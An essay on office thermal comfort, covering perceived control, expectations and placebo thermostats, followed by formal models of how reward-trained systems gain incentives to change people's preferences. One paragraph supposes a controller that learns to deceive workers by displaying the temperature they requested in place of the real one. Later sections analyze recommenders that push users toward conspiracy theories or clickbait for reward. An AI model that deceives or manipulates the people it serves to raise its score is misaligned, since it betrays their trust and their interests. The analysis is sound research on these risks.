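The finding doesn't require this explanation, however. People in the same room differ in clothing, activity and taste, so holding the temperature steady will leave some of them too warm and others too cold all day. Small deviations may also be too slight to bother anyone. *Air temperature thresholds for indoor comfort and perceived air quality* supports this simpler view. Its analysis of field data found no distinguishable difference in acceptability between a lower and an upper threshold, but acceptability dropped sharply beyond them. Arens and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that tight control wastes energy, but only weak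 evidence that it spoils people.

### What each kind of study rules out

No single design deals with all five rivals, and some of them remain open almost everywhere.

| Design | What it rules out or makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally ventilated offices compared (Parkinson and colleagues) | Occupants setting the temperature to suit themselves; clothing and air movement as the whole explanation for the effect of climate | Acclimatization, learning, use of the scale |
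| Lifelong residents of northern and southern China compared (Luo and colleagues) | Choice of heating system, since the government decided who got district heating | Clothing, acclimatization, learning, use of the scale |
| Migrants rating both regions (Luo and colleagues) | Learning as an explanation for the humidity results | Memory, clothing, use of the scale, who moves and who stays |
| Students from different climates in the same classrooms (Jowkar) | Selection of the current room | Clothing, acclimatization, use of the scale |
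| The same students followed in rooms they control (Amin and colleagues) | Changes in who answers | Selection, habits in using the radiator |
| Migrants tested repeatedly in a chamber (Dong and colleagues) | Selection of the room; acclimatization as an unmeasured cause | Learning, use of the scale |
| People choosing their own temperature in a chamber (ASHRAE) | Clothing, air movement, use of the scale | Whether people want the same in a laboratory as at home |

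A decisive experiment would randomly assign similar offices to 22 or 26 °C for several months, to remove selection. Afterward, workers would put on the same clothes and choose a temperature in a common room, so that neither context nor the wording of a scale could produce a difference. Measuring sweating and skin temperature would show how much of any difference was due to acclimatization. The offices would then swap temperatures for several more months. Workers who had merely learned what they liked would keep choosing the same temperature, while those whose preferences depended on their office's temperature would see their choices drift again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest moving set-points in small steps to save energy, and an operator who did so in randomly chosen buildings would already be running the first part of this experiment.

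## Expectation and perceived control

The temperature a worker accepts at her desk can differ from the one she chooses in a laboratory. Part of the difference is physical, such as the breeze from an open window. But her comfort vote may also depend on what she expected when she came in and whether she thinks she could do anything about the heat, neither of which a thermometer measures. If so, a system that learns from votes can gain or lose approval without changing the temperature.

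### How beliefs and controls can change a vote

An expectation is a belief about what will happen. *Exploring Information and Comfort Expectations* (Rissetto and Schweiker, 2024) distinguishes thermal expectations, about how a room will feel, from behavioral expectations, about how likely a person is to act on discomfort, for example by turning on a fan. People also use the word for what they feel entitled to. A hotel guest may predict from the reviews that his room will be 28 °C and still think that, for the price, it should be 23 °C. Luo and colleagues use the word in this second sense when they suggest that heated homes raise expectations.

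An accurate forecast could make the guest's vote milder, because the heat doesn't surprise him. An optimistic forecast might lead him to interpret the room in line with what he foresaw and find it pleasant, which psychologists call assimilation, or it might leave him disappointed. A high standard should only make his vote worse. In *Assessment of occupants’ comfort expectations*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Rissetto reports that comfort falls when experience doesn't match expectation.

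Hellwig and Boerstra, writing in the REHVA Journal, divide control into three types, based on Paciuk's 1990 work. *Available control* covers the windows, thermostats, fans and blinds people have, how well they work, and any rules on using them, including dress codes. *Exercised control* is how much people use them. *Perceived control* is how far people believe they can change their conditions.

Exercised control can change a vote physically, since a fan carries heat away from the skin even if the air stays at 28 °C. Perceived control could change the vote without any physical effect, because heat may bother people less if they think they can end it. Hellwig and Boerstra suggest that even comfortable workers feel more confident about their office when they know they could adjust it. Available control affects the vote only if people use it or believe they have it, so an unused fan that nobody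 knows about makes no difference.

People's beliefs about their controls are often wrong. A new employee may think a window opens even though someone painted it shut years ago. At a conference workshop that Hellwig and Boerstra ran in 2016, participants complained about missing temperature knobs, but most also agreed that occupants often don't understand the systems they have. One example was automatic blinds that seemed to occupants to go up and down at random.

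### Comparing people with more and less control

Hellwig and Boerstra cite ProKlimA, a German study of 4,596 office workers, in which 85% wanted control over their indoor climate. In offices with radiators and openable windows, 87% felt they controlled the temperature and air movement. In sealed offices with central air conditioning, only 7% felt they controlled the air movement, and workers were more often dissatisfied. Among 236 Dutch workers in nine modern offices, those who felt more in control rated their comfort about one point higher on a seven-point scale. In a larger Dutch database, 2% of respondents with effective windows and thermostats had taken time off in the past year because of the indoor climate, compared with 14% of those who had neither.

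These are big differences, but sealed offices differ from older ones in many ways besides the windows. Causation could also run from comfort to perceived control. A worker who is never too hot has no reason to test the thermostat and can go on believing that it works, while an overheated colleague has turned it all the way down and found that nothing happens. People who blame the building for making them ill may also be more inclined to blame it for other problems.

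Studies of similar buildings reduce some of these problems. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years* (de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, 2013) describes a reanalysis by Langevin and colleagues of three field studies in centrally air-conditioned buildings. Perceived control correlated with comfort there too, so building type can't fully explain the correlation. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* summarizes a Korean study by Yun and colleagues, in which 77 people in seven university buildings answered questionnaires over a summer. Those who felt they had more control tended to find conditions more acceptable.

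*Operable windows, personal control and occupant comfort* (Brager, Paliaga and de Dear, 2004) compared people with different degrees of control over the windows in one naturally ventilated office building in Berkeley, California. Instruments continuously recorded the conditions at each workstation, and participants filled in a web questionnaire several times a day, giving over 1,000 responses in each of two seasons. People with different degrees of control had significantly different thermal responses to the same conditions, even with the same clothing and activity. Brager and colleagues take this as support for the role of expectations, though it fits perceived control just as well. Desks were not assigned at random, so people with a window to themselves may also have had more daylight, a better view or a more senior job. Each person also answered many times, so the evidence is weaker than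 the number of responses suggests.

#### Control and the heating bill

*A field study to validate the positive effects of individual control* (2014) compared apartments in Beijing whose residents had different degrees of control over their heating. Those with individual control had a lower neutral temperature in winter and judged their comfort more positively. But they could also lower their fees by heating less, which gave them a reason to keep their rooms cooler. People in cooler rooms dress more warmly and may get used to the lower temperature, which would lower their neutral temperature even if believing they had control had no effect.

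Payment affects what people do. In *Comfort, Energy Efficiency and Adoption of Personal Cooling Systems in Warm Environments*, most participants were willing to use personal cooling when it was free, but most didn't want it when they had to pay. *The potential of the adaptive thermal comfort concept* (Hellwig, Teli and Boerstra, 2020) likewise notes that home temperatures may depend on whether residents pay for heat by use or in a lump sum. To separate the effect of payment from that of control in Beijing, researchers would need some residents who had control but paid a flat fee, and others who paid by the meter but couldn't adjust the valve.

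#### A dormitory before and after a change of system

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Where does perceived control come from?*, studied a dormitory in the cold region of China that ran on natural ventilation and then in mixed mode during the same summer. From 922 valid samples, they found that the change affected both perceived control and the factors that influenced it. The building's layout stayed the same, so it can't explain this, but the weather might, because one period followed the other. The result still suggests that perceived control depends partly on how a building operates and not only on the occupant's personality, so an operator who changes the system can change how much control occupants feel they have.

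### Whether control simply provides better conditions

Control might raise comfort simply because people use it. Someone with a window opens it when she is hot and shuts it when she is cold, so she spends more of the day in conditions that suit her. The Dutch and German surveys can't rule out this explanation, and neither can the Beijing study.

Brager and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they found different responses to the same measured conditions. But the same conditions may still suit one person better than another. Suppose it is 26 °C at two desks. The worker who controls a window has chosen to leave it as it is, and would have opened it wider if 26 °C had felt too warm that afternoon. Her neighbor has no such control and has to accept 26 °C whether or not it suits her that day. The neighbor will therefore rate that temperature worse on average, even if beliefs about control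 have no effect on anyone.

In *Experimental study of the influence of anticipated control on human thermal sensation*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2014) removed this advantage by keeping the thermal environment in a climate chamber the same and varying only the psychological conditions. When the room was neutral to warm, participants who expected to have control gave sensation votes 0.4 to 0.5 points lower and comfort votes 0.3 to 0.4 points better. Based on the average slopes that de Dear and Brager found in 1998, that difference in sensation corresponds to 0.8 to 1.0 °C in an air-conditioned building and 1.5 to 1.9 °C in one with openable windows.

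Zhou and colleagues also found that having to pay for cooling had no significant effect on either vote. This suggests that the thought of the bill doesn't alter how people feel at a given temperature. It helps only a little in interpreting the Beijing results, because people at home, unlike those in the chamber, can respond to the bill by changing the temperature.

*Comfort and performance impact of personal control over thermal environment in summer* (Boerstra, te Kulve and colleagues, 2015) found no effect of personal control on comfort. The researchers put 23 people in a room at 28 °C for two sessions of about two and a half hours. In the first session, each person adjusted a desk fan freely. In the second, the researchers ran the fan from the next room, repeating the air speeds that person had chosen. Participants felt much less in control in the second session, but they were equally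 comfortable, had no more symptoms such as headaches, and did better on the performance tests.

The better performance may be due to practice, since the session without control always had to come second. Familiarity with the room could also have made the second session more comfortable and hidden a small benefit of control in the first. If the difference between a person's two comfort votes typically varied by about one point, a study of only 23 people would be more likely to miss than detect an effect as small as the one Zhou and colleagues found. The two experiments therefore don't really contradict each other.

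Other results point to a small effect. *The impact of personal environmental control*, a pilot study, found that giving people more control improved their comfort only marginally, and that energy efficiency fell when they had full control of the thermostat. *A Systematic Review on the Studies of Thermal Comfort* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a chamber comparison of people used to central air conditioning with people used to split units, which serve individual rooms. The two groups' neutral temperatures did not differ significantly. If having their own unit makes people more tolerant, the effect apparently doesn't persist in a laboratory.

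Liu, Zhao and colleagues reasonably call the psychological effects of perceived control "controversial" in *Preliminary exploration of heating room temperature regulation method*. Better-matched conditions probably explain much of the one-point difference in the Dutch offices. Better matching can't explain the result of Zhou and colleagues, so an effect of about half a point in warm rooms is plausible, but this estimate depends heavily on that one series of experiments.

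### Attempts to change expectations

#### Cool Biz

In 2005 the Japanese government was struggling to meet its greenhouse gas commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. Prime Minister Koizumi responded with Cool Biz, a campaign to set office air conditioning at 28 °C in summer and have people dress more lightly. When REHVA asked de Dear how to nudge comfort expectations, he called Cool Biz the best example he had come across and "hugely successful", though perhaps not completely successful.

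In a September 2005 web survey published with his interview, 95.8% of respondents knew of the campaign, but only 32.7% said their office had set the thermostat higher than the year before. The Ministry of the Environment used these answers to estimate that the campaign had saved 460,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and put the saving at 1.14 million tons in 2006. The survey didn't include temperature measurements, and the answers don't show how many offices had reached 28 °C.

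None of these figures measures comfort. Workers may have found 28 °C pleasant, or they may have tolerated it because the Prime Minister set an example by appearing on television without a tie. De Dear recalls that the recommended temperature was later lowered to 27 °C, which could mean that people found 28 °C too warm.

Even favorable comfort votes wouldn't have shown that expectations had changed, since lighter clothes alone make warmer rooms comfortable. By relaxing dress codes, which Hellwig and Boerstra count as part of available control, the campaign also let workers who had never been free to take off a jacket do something about the heat. To isolate expectations, researchers would have had to compare votes before and after the campaign at the same temperature, in the same clothes and with the same freedom to change them.

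#### Messages and personal fans in Karlsruhe

Rissetto and Schweiker measured expectations separately. In August 2021, 76 people each spent three and a half hours alone in a test office in Karlsruhe at 30 °C, with a small remote-controlled ceiling fan, a window they could tilt open and something to drink. A week earlier, they had answered a questionnaire about what they expected of warm rooms and fans, and Rissetto and Schweiker used the answers to sort them into three groups.

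The 30 people who had positive expectations of both the room and the fan were significantly more comfortable than the 27 who expected the fan to be good but the room to be unpleasant. The remaining 19 did not differ significantly from either group. Comfort was the only one of the four judgments that differed between groups; thermal sensation, preference and acceptability did not. That difference could be due to chance, or people may have accurately predicted their own comfort, since those who like heat would expect to be comfortable in a warm room.

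The experiment also tested whether a message could change how people felt. Half the participants watched a short video about sustainability and German energy policy. The other half watched a longer version that also explained how ceiling fans work and their benefits, to appeal to any sense of duty about saving energy. Rissetto and Schweiker conclude that activating this sense of duty can make people more comfortable.

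The coefficients are less encouraging. Among people with low expectations of the room, those who saw the longer video were 0.94 points less comfortable than those who saw the short one. For the group with positive expectations, an interaction of +1.17 turns this into a gain of 0.23 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.34 points for the third group, although its interaction was not statistically significant. Weighted by group size, the longer video was associated with a drop of about a third of a point in average comfort at 30 °C. The message may have reassured people who were already optimistic and irritated those who had expected to be too hot.

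### Thermostats that do nothing

Some office thermostats reportedly aren't connected to anything, and managers leave them in place so that workers feel in control. Others send a request to a central computer, which may change the temperature by only one degree when the dial indicates a change of ten. If perceived control alone makes people more tolerant, even disconnected thermostats could reduce complaints.

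Schweiker, Schakib-Ekbatan and colleagues, in *Is there short-term adaptation to repeated thermal stress relief and pleasure?* (2026), came close to testing this. Sixty people sat in a room at about 30 °C and went through eight cycles of ten minutes without a ceiling fan and five minutes with it. In four of the cycles, the fan came on automatically. In the other four, participants were to press an on-screen button if they wanted the fan. The button gave them little real control, because the fan started anyway if they hadn't pressed it within ten seconds. They couldn't turn the fan off in either condition.

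Votes moved from "warm" to "slightly warm" as soon as the fan started, although the skin of the hand had cooled by less than 0.1 °C. Feeling the air move may have made people expect relief, but the skin sensors may also have been too slow to register the real change. Believing they had started the fan made no detectable difference to how warm participants felt, how pleasant they found it or how relieved they were.

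This is weak evidence against placebo thermostats, because participants may not have believed that the button controlled the fan. They felt only slightly controlled from outside in both conditions, and the difference was marginal. The experiment didn't record who pressed the button or when, and some participants may have noticed that the fan started regardless of what they did. Schweiker and colleagues describe the evidence on control as inconclusive for sensation, pleasantness and relief.

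Zhou and colleagues found that anticipating control improved votes with no change in the room, which gives more reason to think that a dummy thermostat could work. Its effect would probably be greatest on people who never touch it. Comfortable workers can go on believing it works for years, but anyone who is too hot will try it, perhaps several times, and may end up angrier than if there had been no thermostat. A survey could then show that the average worker is more content even though the thermostat hasn't helped those who were too hot.

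A controller could learn to deceive workers without anyone planning it. Suppose it controls both the cooling and the wall display, and is rewarded for keeping complaints low. It might try showing the temperature a worker has asked for instead of the actual one. If complaints fall, training will favor that display just as it would favor better cooling, because the reward depends on the number of complaints and not on whether workers' beliefs are true. A designer who wanted to prevent this false sense of control would have to rule it out explicitly.

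### Automation and preferences about who decides

Automation can have the opposite effect to a dummy thermostat by taking away control that people believed they had. In an air-conditioned office where the average sensation vote is +0.5, Fanger's formula predicts that 10% of workers will be dissatisfied. Suppose the manager replaces the wall thermostats with an automatic controller that holds the same temperature. If losing control affects votes as much as anticipating it did in the chamber, the average vote would rise to about +0.95 and the predicted share of dissatisfied workers to 24%.

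The controller will cool the office by about 0.9 °C to bring the average vote back to +0.5, using extra energy to offset the effect of its own installation. Because it has only temperatures and votes to learn from, its records will look as if the workers prefer the lower temperature. The 0.9 °C estimate assumes that losing control has as large an effect as gaining it, which no one has shown, and comfort did not drop this way when Boerstra and colleagues replayed the fan settings.

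Complaints might also fade with time. Hellwig and colleagues describe a survey of German passive houses, which need very little heating and whose ventilation tends to even out the temperature between rooms. Shortly after moving in, between 50% and 68% of residents found their bedroom too warm. After six months 45% did, and after three years 35%. Hellwig and colleagues see this as a tendency to adapt, but some residents may have learned to run the house better, and others may have given up on having a cool bedroom. A controller that counted complaints would treat all three cases as success.

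The study by Boerstra and colleagues suggests a further problem that may be harder to detect. In the second session, the researchers acted as an almost perfect automatic system, and comfort did not suffer, but about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the session in which they had run the fan themselves. They seem to have cared about how the air speed was set, as well as the speed itself. Comfort votes can't register this preference because participants rate only the room's conditions.

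With 23 participants, though, two-thirds is about 15 people. If the other eight preferred the automatic session, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The German survey is far larger, and its 85% is much too high to be chance. Unlike the experiment, however, it doesn't separate the process from the outcome, so those workers may have wanted control because it would get them a better temperature.

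Some participants may also have wanted control in case their needs changed. A fan setting that suits someone today may not suit her next week, when she has a fever or has cycled to work, and an automatic system that copies her past choices won't account for the change. That would be a preference about future outcomes, which a good enough controller could satisfy, whereas a pure preference about process would remain even if the controller never made a mistake.

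The cause of a temperature may matter in a similar way. *Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation and Its Mapping* (Keeling, Roesch and Clements-Croome, 2016) treats causality as one of four factors that may affect how people judge a thermal event. It distinguishes between events caused by circumstances, by the person judging them and by other occupants. A worker might tolerate a hot afternoon if she attributes it to the sun or to her own decision to leave the blinds up, but not if she attributes it to a colleague who shut the window. It isn't obvious where an automatic controller fits among these causes. People may be more tolerant of its mistakes if they see it as a circumstance, like the weather, than if they see it as somebody else's decision.

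The remaining third of Boerstra's participants did not say they preferred to run the fan themselves. For some people, adjusting a fan is a distraction from work. To respect both groups, an office would have to ask people who should control the fan, which comfort surveys leave out. It could then automate the fans of those who would rather not adjust them and give everyone else a working remote control.

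## Influence on preferences and the incentive to exert it

A controller that keeps an office at 26 °C all summer may leave its workers preferring 26 °C in September. The operator could measure this effect on their preferences. The controller also has an incentive to cause the change if it improves the controller's score, for example because people who like 26 °C cost less to keep comfortable. But even a controller with this incentive may run at 26 °C for some other reason, such as a factory default, in which case the change in preferences is a side effect.

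*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention precisely enough to apply the word to a thermostat. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would suit it just as well were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

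An observer can apply a version of this test from outside by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues tried it on the chatbot GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get an ambulance called. The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, but the extra sentence probably triggered the refusal by making the subject obvious.

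### Decisions when the reward function can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people whose judgments change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

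- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

This is a model of influence because the transition function T lets the system's action change the person's cognitive state θ as well as the world. A cognitive state is broader than a preference in the strict sense, since it includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as beliefs and moods. An office worker who has acclimatized to heat, or who has started to use "neutral" to mean "the usual", may have a new θ even if she would choose the same temperature as before.

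An MDP has a clear standard for the best policy, because there is only one reward function. In a DR-MDP the reward functions can disagree, and the designer has to decide which of them to use for each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets. The one that matters most here is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that moment:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over the whole horizon

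A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks does roughly this, since people click according to what they want at the time.

In one example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would score the conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at 10. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at 100 and inaction at −100. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. Converting Bob therefore gives the highest real-time reward when the horizon is three or more steps.

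Three definitions make "influence" exact. They all rely on an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system never does anything.

The *natural reward evolution* is how the person's cognitive state would develop if the system took no action. Formally, it is the probability distribution P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

A policy π *influences* the reward if it produces a different distribution over θ₀, θ₁, … than π_noop does, so that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

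An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy for that objective influences the reward. If even one optimal policy leaves the reward's natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already defined a narrower kind of incentive. They draw a task as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, one node marks the agent's decision (D) and another marks its score (U, for utility). The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if controlling X is a way to affect the score. To check this, one keeps the agent's actual decision but gives X the value it would have had under a different decision, d. If the expected score changes, and does so for every optimal policy, there is an incentive:

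E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from D through X to U, meaning that the agent must be able to affect X and X must affect the score. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Its strength depends on the numerical values in the model, which may cancel it out.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system picks posts for a user and is scored on the number of clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. For example, a post that stirs up strong emotions could make the user's next clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system instead on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user as they were before seeing the posts. The posts may still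 change the user's opinions, but those changes don't affect the score.

The two definitions therefore treat side effects differently. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over them. But if random actions happen to shift people's preferences, every optimal policy will shift them, and the broad definition counts this as an incentive for influence. It seems a stretch to call this an incentive, but their reason is practical, since people's preferences will change wherever training succeeds.

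The narrow definition is enough for safety only if side effects are mostly harmless. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *stable* when this is true of it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but can survive being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions.

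In their own simulation of what happens without stability, recommender systems choose articles for ten types of user, who are assumed to grow more interested in whatever they see. Copies of the best systems periodically replace the worst. Without intervention, the systems gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. Removing the incentive slows the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but doesn't stop it. Even a system that chooses articles at random causes some drift. This follows from the assumption about users, so it isn't evidence about real readers, but it shows that removing the incentive to influence preferences doesn't necessarily prevent the influence.

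### A thermostat that gains by changing its occupant

A small model shows how a side effect differs from deliberate influence. All its numbers are invented. It is summer, and each week a controller picks a set-point x for an occupant whose neutral temperature is n, which the model also treats as the temperature she prefers. The controller's score for the week is

−(x − n)² + kx

The first term penalizes discomfort. The second rewards warmer set-points because they save cooling energy, and k determines how much the saving counts. The occupant then adapts as in the earlier toy model, so her neutral temperature changes by a(x − n) each week.

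This is a DR-MDP in which n corresponds to θ. It fits best if the occupant pays the electricity bill herself, because R_θ is supposed to be the person's own evaluation.

Let d stand for the gap x − n. Since x = n + d, the week's score is −d² + kd + kn. A controller with a one-week horizon can't do anything about n, so it maximizes −d² + kd. The slope of this expression, −2d + k, is zero when

x − n = k/2

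Now suppose the controller also counts later weeks, with a discount factor g between 0 and 1. Next week's score counts g times as much as this week's, the score after that g² times as much, and so on. A gap of d this week raises the occupant's neutral temperature by ad. If the controller raises its later set-points to match, the increase is permanent and adds k × ad to the score in every later week. With discounting, these gains add up to

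kad × (g + g² + g³ + …) = kad × g/(1 − g)

The controller therefore maximizes −d² + kd + kad × g/(1 − g), and the slope is zero when

x − n = (k/2) × (1 + ag/(1 − g))

For k = 1, a = 0.2 and g = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Controller | Gap between set-point and neutral temperature | Weekly rise in neutral temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One-week horizon | 0.5 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Discounted future, g = 0.9 | 1.4 °C | 0.28 °C |

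Both controllers change the occupant's neutral temperature, but only the far-sighted one chooses its set-point in order to do so. If her neutral temperature were going to rise by 0.1 °C a week whatever the controller did, the one-week controller would still choose a gap of 0.5 °C, because it chooses the gap only to save energy. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the change in her preference is therefore a side effect. If her neutral temperature were going to rise by 0.28 °C a week regardless of the set-point, the far-sighted controller would cut the gap from 1.4 to 0.5 °C. It imposes the extra 0.9 °C of discomfort only to change what she prefers later.

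The extra 0.9 °C lowers this week's score by 0.81, but it also raises the occupant's neutral temperature by a further 0.18 °C. That adds 0.18 to the score every week from then on, or 1.62 in total after discounting. The weekly penalty for discomfort rises from 0.25 to 1.96. The controller raises the set-point again as soon as she adapts, so she is as uncomfortable in the tenth week as in the first.

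The model is reasonable over a few weeks but can't hold for much longer, since her preferred temperature would rise forever. People stop adapting at some point, and there is no more energy to save once the room is as warm as it would be with the cooling off.

With k = 0 the score is just −d², and the best gap is zero for any horizon. The controller matches n, so n stays where it is. The occupant is as adaptable as before, but her adapting would not raise the score, because the controller can satisfy any preference equally well.

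The two definitions classify the one-week controller with k = 1 differently. If her preference would otherwise have stayed the same, every optimal policy for this controller changes it, so the controller has an incentive to change it in the broad sense. It has no such incentive in the narrow sense, because next week's neutral temperature doesn't affect this week's score.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

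Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP. The person has only two possible reward functions, θ_old and θ_new, and starts with θ_old. Nothing happens by chance. The system can switch the person to θ_new only by taking a particular "influence action" in a state it can reach, and the person can never switch back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, if the system follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence action. The theorem then states that if some policy π satisfies

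r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences the person, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, a sufficiently patient system will change the person.

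The proof compares the reward lost in reaching s′ with the reward gained afterward. Reaching s′ takes a limited number of steps, so the loss is limited whatever the horizon. The gain grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so it must exceed the loss when the horizon is long enough.

A variant of the thermostat example illustrates the theorem. Suppose an occupant prefers 24 °C, the controller sets the temperature in half-degree steps, and a single week at exactly 26 °C would permanently change her preference to 26 °C. With k = 1, the best setting that leaves her preference unchanged is 24.5 °C, which scores 24.25 a week. The week at 26 °C scores 22, but afterward the controller can keep the room at 26.5 °C and score 26.25 a week. It loses 2.25 once and gains 2 in every later week, so changing her preference lowers the total score over one or two weeks and raises it over three or more.

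The theorem gives no estimate of how long the horizon must be, and it depends heavily on the assumption that people never change back. If the occupant reverted to 24 °C whenever she came back from vacation, the controller would have to accept the initial loss again each time. The theorem also covers good influence as well as bad. The same inequality holds for a language tutor who bores a student for a month so that the student can enjoy novels for years.

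A short horizon removes some of a system's incentives to change people's preferences. The system can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone if training only counts rewards up to five steps ahead, and it won't give up reward now for a gain that arrives after its horizon ends. Carroll and colleagues cite *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), among others, for the view that designers should keep horizons short.

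But a short horizon still leaves incentives for influence that raises reward immediately. In the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, a system can recommend clickbait or real news. Clickbait gets a higher reward from a user who still trusts the system, but it leaves her disillusioned, which lowers the reward from everything the system recommends afterward. With a horizon of one step, the best policy is to show her clickbait, because the later loss falls outside the horizon. A longer horizon makes news the better choice except at the last step, when there is no later reward to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

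Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive for one kind of influence and create an incentive for another. A video service that stops showing clickbait because it drives viewers away might start encouraging habits that keep them coming back. The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile at two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onward. In another, it is optimal at all odd horizons and no others. Real systems are unlikely to behave so strangely, but the examples show that neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer.

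### The argument premise by premise

The case for expecting trained systems to influence preferences has four premises: people's reactions depend on what the system has already done, some reactions earn a higher score than others, the gain comes soon enough to count, and training finds policies that achieve it. The far-sighted thermostat satisfies all four because its equations assume them. For real systems, each premise is open to objections.

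#### People's reactions depend on the system

In climate chambers, people from around the world choose very similar temperatures, which suggests that *a* in the thermostat model could be close to zero. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing that assuming differences in tastes had explained no significant behavior, and that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain behavior by prices and incomes instead.

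Even if preferences were stable, the controller would still have the incentive, because its score depends on votes. If a warm summer leads workers to vote "neutral" at 26 °C, the controller's score improves equally whether they now prefer that temperature, sweat more efficiently or use the scale differently.

A long horizon can also compensate for slow adaptation. If a is only 0.02, the controller with g = 0.9 chooses a gap of 0.59 °C, barely more than the one-week controller's 0.5 °C. With g = 0.99, which gives weight to the next two years or so, the gap is 1.49 °C.

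#### Some reactions earn a higher score

The thermostat with k = 0 has no incentive to change its users' preferences, even though those preferences are adaptable. The same is true of any system that optimizes only for its users' satisfaction and can satisfy any preference equally well. Perhaps designers could therefore avoid creating this incentive by leaving energy, advertising revenue and everything else except user satisfaction out of the system's objective.

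But few systems can satisfy every preference equally well. Suppose a heat wave is forecast for next week, when the k = 0 controller's equipment won't get the room below 27 °C. The occupant prefers 24 °C. If the controller weighs the two weeks equally, its best choice is to make the room about 0.6 °C too warm this week, so that her preferred temperature rises and she is a little less uncomfortable next week. The controller influences her preference to get a higher score, but this also reduces her total discomfort, and she might well approve.

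A more troubling example from Carroll and colleagues involves a person who becomes a more generous judge. Before being influenced, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterward, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both before and after, she would rather the system left her alone, but real-time reward favors influencing her at every step except the last, because all her scores are higher afterward. Real-time reward could be defended on the grounds that she is better off at 20 than at 5, but only if the numbers mean the same thing before and after, which is doubtful when they come from ratings.

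Designers can instead prevent changes in a person's reactions from affecting the score, as Everitt and colleagues propose. If the thermostat's score used the occupant's original neutral temperature of 24 °C, the controller with k = 1 would hold the room at 24.5 °C however far ahead it planned. Her preference would drift up to 24.5 °C and stop. This works only if the designer can predict how a person would have reacted with their original preferences. A click model trained on people who have already received months of recommendations would include the changes it was meant to exclude.

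#### The gain comes soon enough to count

Many systems choose one item at a time and have no explicit plan for the future. Their incentives may still extend beyond immediate payoffs such as clickbait, because the horizon a designer specifies may not be the one the system ends up optimizing over. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the viewer will watch over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That total depends on everything that happens later in the session. If the company keeps deploying the system, collecting new data and retraining it, this procedure amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

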